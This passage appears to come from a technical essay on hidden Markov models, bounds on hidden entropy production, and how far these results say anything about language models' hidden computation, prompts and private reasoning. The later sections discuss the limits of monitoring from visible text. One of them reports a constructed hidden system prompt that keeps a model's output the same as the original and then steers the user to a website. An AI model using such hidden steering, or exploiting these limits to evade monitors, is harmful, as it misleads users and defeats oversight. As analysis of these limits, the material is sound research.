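A machine can generate the same sequence with less memory by selecting at random, in advance, how to produce the next symbol. It will toss a fair coin with probability 0.98 and repeat the last symbol with probability 0.02. It needs to store the last symbol only when it is going to repeat it. The chance of a repeat is 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.5 = 0.51, as required.

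This machine's memory has three states, toss, repeat 0 and repeat 1. Their probabilities are 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, so their entropy, −Σ p log₂ p, is about 0.16 bits. The predictor cannot save memory in the same way because it has no access to the machine's decision.

Crutchfield, Ellison and Mahoney introduced crypticity in *Time's Barbed Arrow* (2009) to measure how far a process hides its stored information. For prediction forwards in time, it is

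χ = C − E.

C is the entropy of the best predictor's state. E is the mutual information between past and future outputs, the average number of bits that the past gives about the future. For the sequence with repeat probability 0.51, C is 1 bit and E is 0.0003 bits, so the crypticity, C − E, is 0.9997 bits. Seeing every future symbol would reveal almost nothing about the bit that the predictor had stored.

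Any hidden chain that produces the outputs has at least E bits of memory, because the past can affect the future only through the hidden state. But it can have fewer than C bits, as the machine with 0.16 bits does. The need for a large predictor is therefore not evidence that the mechanism is large.

### The difficulty of deciding whether a model is identifiable

In October 2026, Zubia and Jansen analysed how hard it is to decide whether a given HMM is identifiable within a given family. The input is an exact description of the HMM, so the difficulty does not come from noisy or limited data.

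Comparing the outputs of two particular HMMs is easy. If they have n and n′ states and assign the same probability to each string of up to n + n′ − 1 symbols, they do so for every string. An algorithm can check this efficiently without listing the strings. Searching a continuous range of possible alternative HMMs is harder.

Zubia and Jansen prove that an algorithm can always decide identifiability using memory that grows polynomially with the length of the description. This holds for every version of identifiability they consider, including strict, local and generic. However, such an algorithm may take exponential time.

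Some versions of the problem are also provably hard. In one type of family, each probability is a fixed number, a parameter or one minus a parameter, and the same parameter can appear in several places. Deciding strict identifiability in these families is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations has no real solution. If every free probability has its own parameter, the problem is still coNP-hard, so no polynomial-time method exists unless P = NP. Both results hold even with only two visible symbols.

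The proof of the first result turns equations into machines. One example uses the equations xy = 1/4 and x + y = 1, with x and y between 0 and 1. Adding a switch z gives a family of machines with parameters x, y and z. The given machine has all three set to zero. A different machine in the family has the same outputs only if z is 1 and x and y solve the equations. Here x = y = 1/2 is a solution, so the given machine is not identifiable. If the first equation were xy = 1/2, there would be no solution and the machine would be identifiable.

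These results concern the hardest cases, and particular models can be easy to check. Zubia and Jansen leave open whether deciding local or generic identifiability is equally hard.

### When the exceptions are not rare

The natural reply to these examples is that they are exceptions. Allman and colleagues showed that almost every HMM with a given number of states is identifiable from a long enough window of outputs. In the ring, if state 1 leaked a small current and the instrument could detect it, the observer could tell all three states apart and measure all six rates.

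The reply does not help with ion channels. The pore is shut in every closed state, so the current is zero in all of them regardless of the transition rates. Weiss and Nadler point out that hidden Markov models (HMMs) with two states that have the same output distribution are generally non-identifiable. If such an HMM cannot be reduced to fewer states and all its transition probabilities are positive, infinitely many other HMMs produce the same distribution of observations.

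Whether exceptions are rare therefore depends on the class of models. The same problem can arise in an engineered system that reuses a component, because the copies have the same probabilities by design.

The structure of a process can also remove ambiguity about its mechanism. Weiss and Nadler give an example with four states, two of which have the same output distribution. Four of the transitions have zero probability, and these zeros leave no other machine equivalent to it. An observer who knows from a system's design or physics that certain transitions cannot happen may be able to identify the system even if some of its states look alike.

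Even an identifiable model can be so close to an unidentifiable one that estimating its rates takes an impractical amount of data. Ball reports a comparison by Fredkin and Rice of two channels, each with one open state followed by two closed states in a chain. In the first channel, the rate from the nearer closed state to the farther one is 91 and the rate back is 4. In simulations, 1,000 closed periods were enough to estimate the rates well. The second channel has these two rates swapped, so its visits to the farther state are rare and brief. Its estimates were still poor with 10,000 closed periods.

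An imperfect instrument can create similar problems even in the simplest model. Ball simulated a channel with one open and one closed state, which stayed open for 0.30 milliseconds and closed for 0.88 milliseconds on average. The simulated recording missed any period shorter than 0.2 milliseconds. With 10,000 pairs of observed periods, averages of 0.30 and 0.89 milliseconds fitted the data about as well as averages of 0.11 and 0.22. The second solution describes a much faster channel whose short openings and closings mostly escape detection. Ball notes that inspecting the original current record can sometimes show which solution is right, and that otherwise the experimenter can observe the same channel under different conditions.

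## When lower bounds on hidden activity become vacuous

If any process in the identified set is in equilibrium, the best possible lower bound on entropy production is zero. A weak method can also return zero even when every process in the set is driven. A positive bound can still be too small to add to what is already known.

### No ceiling on hidden dissipation

Suppose a second three-state ring sits beside the observed system and neither affects the other. The display depends only on the first system. A trajectory of the whole is a pair (γ, η) with probability p(γ)q(η), so the log-ratio that defines entropy production splits into two parts:

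ln [p(γ)q(η) / (p(γ*)q(η*))] = ln [p(γ)/p(γ*)] + ln [q(η)/q(η*)].

The total entropy production is therefore the sum of the two separate ones. If the second ring jumps clockwise at rate 2s and counter-clockwise at rate s, it adds s ln 2, which can be any positive number. Changing s leaves every statistic of the display the same, so no analysis of the outputs alone can give an upper bound on the total.

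Entropy production also has no ceiling when every hidden state affects the output, so excluding idle rings from a model does not solve the problem. In the second rival to the ion channel in the previous section, the channel closes into state 1 and never opens from it. A nearby model in the same family opens from state 1 at a tiny rate ε, with slight changes to the other rates. It produces the same record as the original ring, but its entropy production is about (1/3) ln (7/ε). For an ε of one millionth that is 5.25, compared with 0.693 for the original, and it grows without limit as ε shrinks. Ehrich found the same effect in the search through four-state networks.

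### The ring seen through two symbols

Let the display show A when the ring is in one particular state and B when it is in either of the other two. The ion channel has the same arrangement, with A for open and B for closed.

As in the channel, the lengths of successive visits are independent, with one distribution, f_A, for visits to A and another, f_B, for visits to B. Mathematicians call such a record an alternating renewal process. Take a stretch that begins with an entry into A and ends with an exit from A, with visits of lengths a₁, b₁, a₂, b₂ and so on up to aₙ. Its probability density is proportional to

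f_A(a₁) f_B(b₁) f_A(a₂) … f_B(bₙ₋₁) f_A(aₙ).

Reversing the stretch puts the same factors in the opposite order, which does not change their product. Every stretch is therefore exactly as likely as its reversal, so the trace irreversibility is zero, and neither longer blocks nor more data can raise it. The apparent entropy production is also zero, since the display changes from A to B as often as from B to A. For the same reason, there is no net current to use in the uncertainty relation for steady currents. Lucente, Baldovin and colleagues (2024) point out in *Conceptual and practical approaches for investigating irreversible processes* that this happens whenever a display separates one state from all the others, whether or not the system is driven.

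The ring's driving is nevertheless visible in the time it spends in B, which has the density

f_B(t) = 1.089 × 1.586 e^(−1.586t) − 0.089 × 4.414 e^(−4.414t).

The negative second weight rules out detailed balance, as it did for the ion channel. Skinner and Dunkel (2021), in *Estimating entropy production from waiting time distributions*, prove this result and credit it to a 2008 paper by Tu.

Let rᵢ be the rate at which state i of B exits to A. Under detailed balance, the flow from A into state i equals the flow from i back to A, which is pᵢrᵢ. A visit to B therefore starts in state i with probability proportional to pᵢrᵢ. If Gᵢⱼ(t) is the probability that a visit that started in i is still under way and in j after time t, then

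f_B(t) ∝ Σ pᵢ rᵢ Gᵢⱼ(t) rⱼ.

Detailed balance also makes the table √pᵢ Gᵢⱼ(t) / √pⱼ symmetric. The sum can be written as this table multiplied on both sides by the same list of numbers, xᵢ = √pᵢ rᵢ. This symmetric table splits into perpendicular directions, each decaying at its own real rate. The coefficient of each exponential is the square of x's component along the corresponding direction, so it cannot be negative.

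The negative weight is easy to miss by eye because the density f_B falls from the start, without the peak that would be the most obvious sign of driving. But f_B bends downwards at first, which a sum of decaying exponentials with positive weights never does.

Amann, Schmiedl and Seifert (2010), in *Can one identify non-equilibrium in a three-state system...?*, identified all the cases in which such a record proves that a three-state system is driven. Previously, the accepted evidence was an oscillation in the autocorrelation function, which measures how a reading relates to later ones. The ring's autocorrelation does oscillate, but the oscillation is too faint to detect in practice. The correlation falls as e^(−4.5t) cos(0.866t), and its first dip below zero is only about 0.00002 of its starting value.

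Even the better test needs accurate data. Amann and colleagues roughly estimate that errors of 5% in the fitted decay rates cause errors of 10% or more in the quantities their test compares. The ring passes the test by about 12%, so such errors could make it unclear whether the ring is driven.

A simpler test uses only the mean and the mean square of the time in B. If the weights are non-negative, ⟨t²⟩ is at least 2⟨t⟩². For the ring, ⟨t²⟩/⟨t⟩² is 27/14, or about 1.93. An observer would need roughly 3,000 visits to B to measure a ratio two standard errors below 2.

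Skinner and Dunkel turned this ratio into a lower bound by searching for the least dissipative network that produces it, with more and more hidden states until the answer stopped changing. For a ratio slightly below 2, their result is approximately

σ ≥ 8 (2 − ⟨t²⟩/⟨t⟩²) / (⟨t⟩_A + ⟨t⟩_B),

where the denominator is the average length of a visit to A plus that of a visit to B. For the ring, the formula gives 0.57.

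If the observer also knows that the system has exactly three states, the bound rises further, to 0.693. This is the lowest entropy production of any member of the equivalent family, and the original ring attains it. The record is therefore consistent with any value from 0.693 upwards.

The same data have now given bounds of 0, about 0.57 and 0.693, so whether a bound is vacuous depends on the estimator and its assumptions as well as on the data. Ehrich left open whether the best bound falls to the trace irreversibility as the observer allows more and more hidden states. For this record it does not, because the trace irreversibility is zero and Skinner and Dunkel's positive bound allows any number of hidden states.

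### Driving that the record cannot show

For some driven systems, no estimator can give a valid lower bound on entropy production above zero. Suppose an observer can't distinguish between two B states. The system leaves A for each of them at rate 1, returns from the first at rate 1 and from the second at rate 10, and jumps between them at rate 0.1 each way. The product of the rates around the cycle is ten times larger in one direction than in the other, and the entropy production rate is 0.092. But the time spent in B follows a mixture of two exponentials with positive weights, 0.511 and 0.489, so an equilibrium system could produce the same observations.

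An equilibrium system with no link between the two B states can produce the same record. It enters the first B state at rate 1.022 and leaves it at 1.099, and it enters the second at 0.978 and leaves it at 10.101. Visits to B have the same distribution as before. The network has no cycle around which anything can circulate, so detailed balance holds. The identified set contains this system, so any valid lower bound must be zero.

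The same construction works with more than two B states if all the decay rates are real and all the weights are positive. *Parameter inference and nonequilibrium identification for Markovian systems based on coarse-grained observations* (Wu and Jia, 2024) proves that the test is exact for three states seen through two symbols. If the test does not detect driving, some three-state equilibrium system fits the record perfectly.

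### Gaussian signals

A signal is Gaussian if its readings at every set of times have a joint normal distribution. Such signals are common because they arise whenever the forces in a system are linear, like those of ideal springs, and the noise is Gaussian.

A single stationary Gaussian signal has the same distribution forwards and backwards. A joint normal distribution depends only on the means and covariances of its variables. In a stationary signal, the mean is constant and the covariance of two readings depends only on the time between them, so reversing the record changes neither.

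Lucente, Baldassarri and colleagues (2022), in *Inference in non-equilibrium systems from incomplete information*, illustrate this with two coupled coordinates held at different temperatures:

dx₁/dt = −αx₁ + λx₂ + noise at temperature T₁

dx₂/dt = −γx₂ + μx₁ + noise at temperature T₂.

The entropy production is (λT₂ − μT₁)² / [T₁T₂(α + γ)]. With α = γ = 2, λ = μ = 1, T₁ = 1 and T₂ = 4, heat flows steadily from the second coordinate to the first, and the entropy production is 0.5625. The entropy production grows without bound as T₂ increases, but x₁ on its own remains reversible.

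Lucente and colleagues also compared the average path between two points with the average path back. When both coordinates are included, the paths coincide only if the two temperatures are equal. When they applied this and similar tests to one coordinate alone, they found perfect symmetry in every case.

An observer who records both coordinates can immediately tell the direction of time, because the hot coordinate leads the cold one. In the example with T₂ = 4, the covariance between the hot coordinate now and the cold one later initially rises with the delay, at a rate of 0.75. If the cold coordinate is measured first instead, the covariance initially falls at the same rate.

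An observer who can access only one coordinate can disturb the system and compare its response with its spontaneous fluctuations. In equilibrium, the response and the fluctuations have a fixed relationship. Lucente and colleagues suggest that existing records taken under different conditions can sometimes replace this experiment. Their method requires knowing how the conditions, such as temperature, enter the equations.

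Assumptions about the hidden motion can also help. Di Terlizzi (2025), in *Force-free kinetic inference of entropy production*, assumes that friction dominates inertia and that the noise in each coordinate is independent of the noise in the others. If C(t) is the autocovariance of one visible coordinate and D is its diffusion coefficient, then

σ ≥ −C″(0)/D,

where C″(0) is the curvature of C immediately after zero delay. In equilibrium, C is a sum of decaying exponentials with non-negative weights, so its curvature is never negative and the bound gives nothing. A negative curvature is evidence of driving, much like the negative weight in the ring's dwell times.

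In the two-temperature example, the curvature for x₁ is negative only if the second coordinate is more than nine times as hot as the first. At T₂ = 4 the formula gives a lower bound of −1.25, which is vacuous. At T₂ = 16 it gives 1.75, about half the true value of 3.52.

This does not contradict the theorem about Gaussian signals. The record of x₁ is still reversible at T₂ = 16, and some equilibrium process could in principle produce it, but not one that meets Di Terlizzi's assumptions. Inertia matters here because the position autocovariance of a heavy object swinging on a spring in equilibrium also curves downwards.

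The bound fails, for example, on recordings of flickering red blood cell membranes. The recordings that Di Terlizzi and co-workers had analysed earlier were Gaussian with a positive curvature, so the bound excluded nothing, and the team had to fit a specific model of the cell to estimate its entropy production. Manikandan and colleagues obtained a small positive bound from membrane flickering by using currents instead.

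### Thresholds

Several bounds, including Pietzonka and Coghi's bound for ticks, are trivial until some statistic crosses a threshold. If each entry into A counts as a tick on the ring seen through two symbols, the Fano factor is 11/21, or 0.524. This is just above the threshold of 1/2 for ticks produced in only one direction, so the bound is zero, even though the distribution of times in B proves that the ring is driven.

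Seifert describes another bound, due to Dechant and colleagues, for systems in which friction dominates inertia. It uses any bounded quantity A with mean zero:

σ ≥ [4/(A_max − A_min)²] × [⟨A²⟩/τ − D_A].

Here τ is the correlation time, the area under the autocorrelation function normalized to start at 1. D_A is half the rate at which the mean squared change in A grows at short times, and sets the initial slope of the correlation. The second bracket is positive only if the correlation time is shorter than that of a single exponential with the same initial slope. At equilibrium the correlation time is longer, because the fastest components decay first and leave slower ones behind. It may also be longer in a driven system, and the right-hand side is then negative.

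Persistent oscillations give a stronger bound, though it is still a conjecture except when the noise is weak. If an autocorrelation function completes N oscillations before its amplitude falls by a factor of e, each oscillation should produce at least 4π²N of entropy. For systems of discrete states, the conjecture applies only when N exceeds 1/(2π), or about 0.16. The ring's N is 0.03, so this bound also gives no information about it.

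Strong driving can also make a lower bound loose. Skinner and Dunkel simulated a cell's receptor as a ring of five states, in which the observer could tell only whether the receptor was in its one unbound state or in one of four bound states. Their lower bound on entropy production was reasonably close to the true value at intermediate driving. At weak driving, an equilibrium system could have produced the same variance in how long the receptor stayed bound, so the lower bound was zero. The lower bound fell far below the true value at strong driving, because a system with more hidden states could have produced the same variance with much less entropy production.

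### Positive bounds that are far too small

A lower bound on dissipation can be positive and still add nothing to what an observer already knows about the amount. Seifert reports an analysis of swimming sperm in which applying the uncertainty relation to the beating of the tail gave a bound of about 100 k_B per second, about five orders of magnitude below the dissipation expected from the fluid's viscosity. A model with strongly coupled molecular motors in the tail may explain the gap.

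The gap is much larger for the human brain. Seifert cites an analysis of brain activity that gave a lower bound on entropy production of about 0.1 k_B per second. The brain uses about 20 watts, which at room temperature corresponds to roughly 5 × 10²¹ k_B per second, so the bound is too small by a factor of about 5 × 10²². Seifert attributes such small values to the few effective dimensions that experiments can access.

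Skinner and Dunkel obtained similarly small lower bounds on entropy production from visit times. The periods for which one mammalian gene stays switched off imply at least 2.2 k_B per hour. They derived between 2.4 and 4.1 k_B per hour, depending on the herd, from how long cows lie down before standing up, and remarked that this was a significant underestimate. Their estimates from the regularity of heartbeats are larger, at 280 k_B per second for young humans and 2,360 k_B per second for mice. But the formula behind the heartbeat estimates comes from a search restricted to continuous hidden motion. These estimates are not guaranteed lower bounds, because a network of discrete states might keep time as regularly while producing less entropy.

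The scale of these numbers is expected, because each event in a coarse record gives only a little evidence about the direction of time. If an observer sees a pattern a million times and never sees its reversal, the data support a likelihood ratio of about a million, whose natural logarithm is only about 14. Di Terlizzi notes that methods based on irreversibility typically need records whose length grows exponentially with the entropy production. Direct counting therefore cannot give a bound close to the dissipation of a large organ.

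The usefulness of a lower bound on entropy production depends on the question. If a molecule might be in equilibrium, any reliable positive bound shows that it is driven. A living brain is already known to be driven, so a bound of 0.1 k_B per second rules out no plausible rate. Lucente and colleagues note in their 2022 paper that a lower bound can miss even the order of magnitude, particularly in macroscopic systems.

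### What restores content

Additional variables help most when they reveal a circulation that can't be seen in one variable alone. Di Terlizzi tested this on a model of the hair bundle, a sensory structure in the bullfrog's ear that oscillates spontaneously. The model's two variables are the positions of the bundle and of the molecular motors that pull on it. With both visible, a formula based only on these positions recovered the entropy production with an average error of about 5%, for values from 20 to 10,000 k_B per second. With only the bundle visible, the curvature bound recovered about half of the entropy production when the motors were most active.

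A better grouping of states can make driving easier to detect even if the number of symbols stays the same. Wu and Jia compared two displays of one four-state system over a range of rates. They could detect driving only far from equilibrium when the display separated one state from the other three, but at every non-equilibrium setting in the range when it divided the states into two pairs.

The second display reveals more because each symbol now stands for more than one state, so the lengths of successive visits can be correlated. A long visit to A followed by a short visit to B may be more common than a short visit to B followed by a long visit to A, but in equilibrium the two orders are equally common. The first display cannot show this asymmetry because its visits are independent.

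Restricting the class of hidden processes raises the bound without any new data, as knowing the number of states did for the ring. But if the ring might have a fourth state, an observer can no longer rely on 0.693 and must use a weaker bound that allows for that state.

An upper bound on hidden activity requires a different kind of knowledge, because resolving one part of a system better does not limit what another part dissipates. For a cell, the bound might come from the fuel supply or from heat measurements. Seifert puts the current limit of heat measurements in water at about a picowatt, which is far too coarse to detect a single molecular reaction that releases a few k_BT. For a language model, the architecture can set an upper bound on unseen computation.

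## Whether the theorems apply to a language model

The theorems about hidden chains and hidden dissipation concern processes that remain random even when the observer knows the whole trace. For example, the recorded path of a bead does not determine the chemical steps of the motor that pulls it. In a transformer, by contrast, the weights and the text together determine every activation. Most of the inequalities still hold for a transformer, but we can learn much less from them about what happens inside it.

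### The entropy production of a text

Sagawa extends stochastic thermodynamics to models of this kind. A fixed function Φ maps the tokens so far to the latent state hₜ. The probability P of a whole text is the product of the probabilities the model gives each token in turn.

The framework also needs a backward process. Sagawa builds one from the same function Φ and the same output probabilities, but feeds in the tokens in the opposite order. The backward process computes new latent states from the reversed text and does not retrace the original ones. A transformer uses the same weights at every step, so the probability of the backward path is simply the probability that the model would write the reversed text. The entropy production of one text is therefore

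σ(y) = ln P(y₁, y₂, …, y_T) − ln P(y_T, …, y₂, y₁).

Its average over the texts the model writes is a relative entropy, so it is never negative. This average is the trace irreversibility of a text of fixed length.

Suppose a model writes only the letters A, B and C, and starts with each with probability 1/3. It follows each letter with the next one in the cycle A, B, C with probability 2/3, and with the previous one with probability 1/3. The text ABCA has probability (1/3)(2/3)³ and its reversal, ACBA, has probability (1/3)(1/3)³, so σ is 3 ln 2, or 2.08. Each letter after the first adds 0.231 to σ on average, as does each jump on the three-state ring.

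An experimenter studying a molecular motor has to wait for rare reversals to occur. A language model gives the probability of any text, however unlikely, so it is enough to evaluate the text and its reversal once each. The calculation requires the probability of every token in the reversed text, and commercial services that disclose probabilities for only a few likely tokens at each position will usually omit most of these.

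### Reversing tokens and reversing sentences

Sagawa tried the method on GPT-2, a small transformer that OpenAI released in 2019, by sampling 516 texts of 120 tokens each and comparing the probability of each text with that of its reversal. The values of σ were well above zero, mainly because of grammar. Reversing "This is a book" gives "book a is This", and GPT-2 assigns an extremely low probability to such strings whatever their subject.

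To remove this effect, Sagawa reversed the order of the sentences and kept the order of the tokens within each one. Each text then has to end with a full stop or similar mark, because otherwise two different texts could have the same reversal and the average would no longer be a relative entropy. Sagawa cut each text after its last such mark and dropped the 3% of texts that had none. The average entropy production was still positive but much smaller.

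The average entropy production also depended on block size. Reversing groups of two or three sentences gave lower averages than reversing single sentences. Blocks with a fixed number of tokens gave higher averages than whole sentences of similar size, presumably because they split sentences. A text therefore has no single entropy production, because the value depends on what is reversed.

A second experiment tested whether reversal by sentences detects the order of events. Five other language models each wrote 100 "causal" and 100 "non-causal" texts of four sentences. In one causal text, a glass slips from a woman's hand, falls and breaks, and she sweeps up the pieces. One non-causal text lists four facts about how people play musical instruments. GPT-2 supplied the probabilities for all the texts.

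The table covers every pairing of a causal text with a non-causal text. It gives the percentage of pairs in which the causal text had the higher entropy production per token. A figure of 50% would mean that neither type of text tended to have the higher value.

| Model that wrote the texts | Reversal by sentences | Reversal by tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 73% | 33% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 64% | 40% |
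| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 63% | 55% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 55% | 54% |
| GPT-5.6 Pro | 55% | 27% |

With reversal by sentences, the first three differences were statistically significant and the last two could be due to chance. When Sagawa repeated the analysis with Qwen3-4B-Base, which has about 30 times as many parameters as GPT-2, all five were significant. With reversal by tokens, the direction of the difference depended on which model generated the texts.

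Sagawa says that the method mixes together causal dependence, mere order in time and the conventions of storytelling, and does not claim that it measures causal structure. The glass story shows the effect of storytelling conventions. Its later sentences refer to the glass as "it", so the reversed story uses the pronoun before naming the glass. That alone could make the reversed story less probable, even for a model that had learned nothing about why glasses break.

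*Separating causal texts from non-causal texts is not evidence of entropy production* (2026), a reply to Sagawa, rejects the inference in its title. The definition of σ gives a reason for caution, because the average cannot be negative over the model's own texts but can be negative over texts from another source. If another writer went around the cycle A, B, C mostly backwards, the letter-writing model would assign those texts an average of −0.231 per letter. The second experiment therefore measures how well the sentence order of other models' texts fits GPT-2's statistics, not how irreversible GPT-2's own output is.

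A model's average prediction error cannot replace the comparison with reversed text. *Reversal Invariance* (Sahasrabudhe, 2025) points out that the lowest achievable error is the same for a text and its reversal, since both have the same entropy per token. The paper also argues that any network has the same error on both, up to a relabelling of tokens. But in the proof, the network reads the reversed text from its end, which restores the original order.

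### Text irreversibility and heat

For a molecular motor, a physical model connects each jump to an amount of heat. Sagawa's framework has no heat bath and no such connection, and Sagawa states that the result does not directly measure the energy the hardware uses.

Changing the sampling temperature shows how weakly the two quantities are related. This temperature is a setting, unrelated to heat, that divides the logits before the softmax. In the letter-writing model, raising it from 1 to 2 reduces the odds of a forward step from 2:1 to about 1.41:1 and the irreversibility from 0.231 to 0.059 per letter. Lowering it to 0.5 raises the irreversibility to 0.832, but the network performs the same arithmetic at all three temperatures.

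Sagawa suggests that the text's entropy production may be a lower bound on the computer's physical entropy production. To argue this, Sagawa treats the computer's full physical state as a Markov process and applies the coarse-graining inequality. Sagawa also assumes that the computer, under physical time reversal, would produce the reversed text with the probability that the model assigns to it.

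There is no reason to expect this of a real computer. It adds each new token to its memory, so a film of the machine played backwards would show tokens disappearing from the end of a finished text, rather than being written in the opposite order. When a record lists jumps, reversal must turn each jump into its opposite, and the opposite of writing a token is deleting it. Without Sagawa's assumption, the number is not a lower bound on the hardware's heat.

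Even if the assumption were true, the bound would be too low to be useful in practice. For a text with an entropy production of 1,000, the minimum heat at room temperature would be about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ joules, while a chip that draws 100 watts uses 100 joules every second.

### Playing the activations backwards

The coarse-graining inequality does not give a bound on the model's unseen computation, because the activations are not random. To get such a bound, we would include the activations in the trajectory and use the irreversibility of the text as a lower bound on the irreversibility of text and activations together.

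The full trajectory is the sequence (h₁, y₁), (h₂, y₂), …, (h_T, y_T). The backward trajectory starts with the token y_T and the state h_T, which the model computed from the whole text. But after processing only y_T, the model is in the state Φ(y_T). Unless these two states are equal, the model cannot produce the backward trajectory, so that trajectory has probability zero and the log-ratio in the definition of entropy production is infinite.

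In a small example from Sagawa, each new state is twice the old state plus three times the new token, starting from zero. With the tokens 1 and then 2, the states are 3 and then 12. The reversed record would have the states 12 and then 3, but a model that reads the tokens in reverse order, 2 and then 1, has the states 6 and then 15.

Sagawa makes this point about recurrent networks, which update a state of fixed size at each step, and gives it as a reason to define entropy production from the tokens alone. The extension to transformers and its consequences for monitoring are inferences that Sagawa does not make.

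The inequality remains true, but its lower bound of 0.231 per letter is uninformative because the joint irreversibility is infinite. It is infinite whether a network has one layer or a hundred, so it cannot measure how much the network computes. The exceptions are models whose state depends only on the latest token, such as a simple Markov chain.

Small numerical errors would make the value finite but no more useful, because it would depend mainly on how precisely the machine computes. Suppose each state in Sagawa's example includes a random error of typical size ε. The mismatch between the states then adds about 306/ε² to the log-ratio for the tokens 1 and 2, which is 30,600 for an error of 0.1 and about three million for an error of 0.01.

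Another option is to reverse only the text and recompute the activations from it, as Sagawa's backward process does. The tokens then determine the activations in both directions, so the joint irreversibility equals that of the text. This makes the bound tight, but it leaves no hidden irreversibility to bound.

In either case, we cannot tell from the text how much computation produced it. A lookup table with nine probabilities and a transformer with a hundred layers could both write the letters A, B and C as described, with the same 0.231 per letter. If a model answers a difficult question with a single token, the answer is the same in reverse, so σ is zero however much computation the model used.

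Sagawa's calculations for a Kalman filter give a similar result. A Kalman filter normally estimates a changing quantity from noisy readings, but here it generates the readings. With one-dimensional readings, the total entropy production levelled off as the record grew, so the amount per step fell towards zero, even though the filter carried out the same update at every step.

The text does bound how much information the latent states lose when the model reads a text in reverse. Each state summarizes the later tokens and may discard information about the token that came before them. Sagawa proves that this loss, summed over all positions and averaged over the model's texts, cannot exceed the average entropy production. The rest of the entropy production comes from using probabilities learned for forward prediction to predict earlier tokens from later ones.

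In the letter-writing model, a state that stores the last letter loses nothing, so all of the 0.231 comes from this second source. The bound is of little use to a monitor because it describes how the model would handle reversed text, which is rarely part of its input. Calculating the loss itself would also require summing over every possible earlier text.

### Reconstructing the state from the text

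Engineers call a system observable if its outputs determine its internal state. Liu, Soatto and colleagues (2024) applied this idea to language models in *Meanings and Feelings of Large Language Models*. They define the state as the tokens in the model's context window and treat the activations as a fixed function of those tokens.

Their first theorem is that an observer who sees the output can reconstruct the last t tokens of the state after t steps, and the whole state after c steps. The proof is that each new token enters the window and pushes out the oldest, so after c steps the window contains only tokens the observer has seen. With a window of four tokens and an unknown prompt, the observer knows the full state once the model has written four tokens. An observer who also sees the prompt knows the state from the start.

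The theorem assumes that the model chooses each token by a fixed rule, but the argument also works for random sampling, since the observer sees which token was chosen. The amount of output the observer must see is a bigger limitation. If a model has a context window of 100,000 tokens, an unseen prompt can affect its state until the model has written 100,000 tokens.

In a second theorem, Liu and colleagues prove that the guarantee can fail if the model feeds a list of numbers back into itself instead of a token, because some models of this kind have states that no observer can reconstruct from the output.

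A system prompt, which a provider adds before the user's text, can also prevent reconstruction if the provider keeps it secret and it stays in the context window. Liu and colleagues tested a very simple case. They gave GPT-2 and LLaMA-2-7B, an open model from Meta, 100 different one-token system prompts, followed by sentences from film reviews. The models always chose the most likely next token. The largest group of system prompts that produced identical outputs, up to 100 tokens long, contained 35% of the prompts for GPT-2 and 20% for LLaMA-2-7B, even though the activations differed.

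Liu and colleagues also tried hidden prompts made by averaging the numerical representations of ten tokens. The largest groups then contained about 70% of the prompts for GPT-2 and 15% for LLaMA-2-7B. In a third design, a hidden slot stored a mixture of the most likely tokens from the previous step, and the observer did not know how many tokens, from 1 to 20, were in the mixture. About 80% of the possible settings gave the same output for GPT-2, and 30% for LLaMA-2-7B.

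A better user prompt can reveal more about the hidden system prompt. For GPT-2 with 1,000 possible system prompts, Liu and colleagues searched for the user prompt that best separated them, and reduced the largest indistinguishable group to about 1% of the system prompts. However, the search could use lists of numbers that do not correspond to any tokens, so an ordinary user might not be able to type the result.

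Identical outputs so far do not guarantee identical outputs later. Liu and colleagues asked LLaMA-2-7B whether large language models are dangerous. With a harmless system prompt, the model explained what language models are. They then constructed a second hidden prompt under which the model produced exactly the same first sentence and then directed the user to a website. Making such prompts took them less than ten minutes on older graphics cards.

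### Knowing the state and knowing the mechanism

Under the observability theorem, an observer can reconstruct the tokens in the context window. Computing activations from those tokens requires the model's weights, so an outside auditor who has only the full text cannot compute the activations.

Complete knowledge of the output probabilities would not determine the activations either. The last step of a transformer multiplies the final activations h by a matrix W to get the logits. For any invertible matrix S, a second model could have the activations Sh and the output matrix WS⁻¹. Its logits would be

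(WS⁻¹)(Sh) = Wh,

exactly as before. The same kind of cancellation makes different hidden Markov models equivalent. A model with different layers, or a very large lookup table, could also give the same probabilities for every text that fits in the window. Theorems about hidden Markov models do not help to choose among these, since they concern a different class of models.

### What remains random for an outside observer

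A deployed language model is usually part of a larger system, and an outside observer sees only some of it. System prompts, private reasoning, tool results and stored memories can differ between conversations that look the same from outside. The theorems can apply to these hidden variables because the visible text does not determine them.

Suppose a provider assigns each user at random to one of r undisclosed prompts. Three fresh conversations with the same user, opened in the same way, are independent once we fix the prompt, as Kruskal's theorem requires. If the observer knows r and the prompts lead to sufficiently different replies, the frequencies of triples of replies determine the share of users who have each prompt and the probability of each reply under that prompt. They do not determine the wording of the prompts, because two wordings may have the same effect.

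Private reasoning is text that the model writes before or between its visible replies. The model samples these tokens at random, so the probability of the visible text is a sum over all the private texts that could accompany it, like the sum over hidden paths in an HMM. Because the softmax gives every token a positive probability, the irreversibility of the combined token sequence is also finite. The irreversibility of the visible text is a lower bound on that of the combined sequence, provided that reversing the sequence and removing the private tokens gives the same result in either order.

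Whether this condition holds depends on how the system separates private from visible text. It holds if each token carries its own label, but it can fail if a special marker opens the private part, because reversing the sequence puts the marker after the tokens it should hide.

A valid bound on private reasoning can still be uninformative. Suppose the letter-writing model writes its letters privately and, after each one, shows the user only whether it was an A. The visible record is then equally likely in both directions, for the same reason as when the ring is seen through two symbols, although the private letters have an irreversibility of 0.231 per letter. Even a positive bound would not reveal how long the reasoning was, since a private text of fair coin tosses has zero irreversibility at any length.

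The recovery theorems for HMMs do not cover language models with tools and memories. The visible symbols in an HMM do not affect the hidden states, but in a conversation with such a model they do, because a user's question influences what the model searches for and which notes it saves.

The general lower bound on irreversibility can apply to a language model if, at some level of description, the combined state of the model, its tools and its memory depends only on the previous combined state. But the uncertainty relation and the waiting-time bounds also assume a steady state, and a conversation that builds up context from nothing is not in a steady state. Applying them would be easier to justify for an agent that runs for a long time and repeats the same kind of task under stable conditions.

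## What chosen prompts and token probabilities add to sampled text

A log of conversations contains only the prompts that other people happened to write. An auditor who writes the prompts can choose the ones that reveal most, even if they almost never come up in ordinary use. Choosing prompts or having access to token probabilities can replace an infeasible computation with a few thousand queries. In principle, though, choosing prompts adds nothing, since an endless log would eventually include every short prompt.

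### Noisy parity

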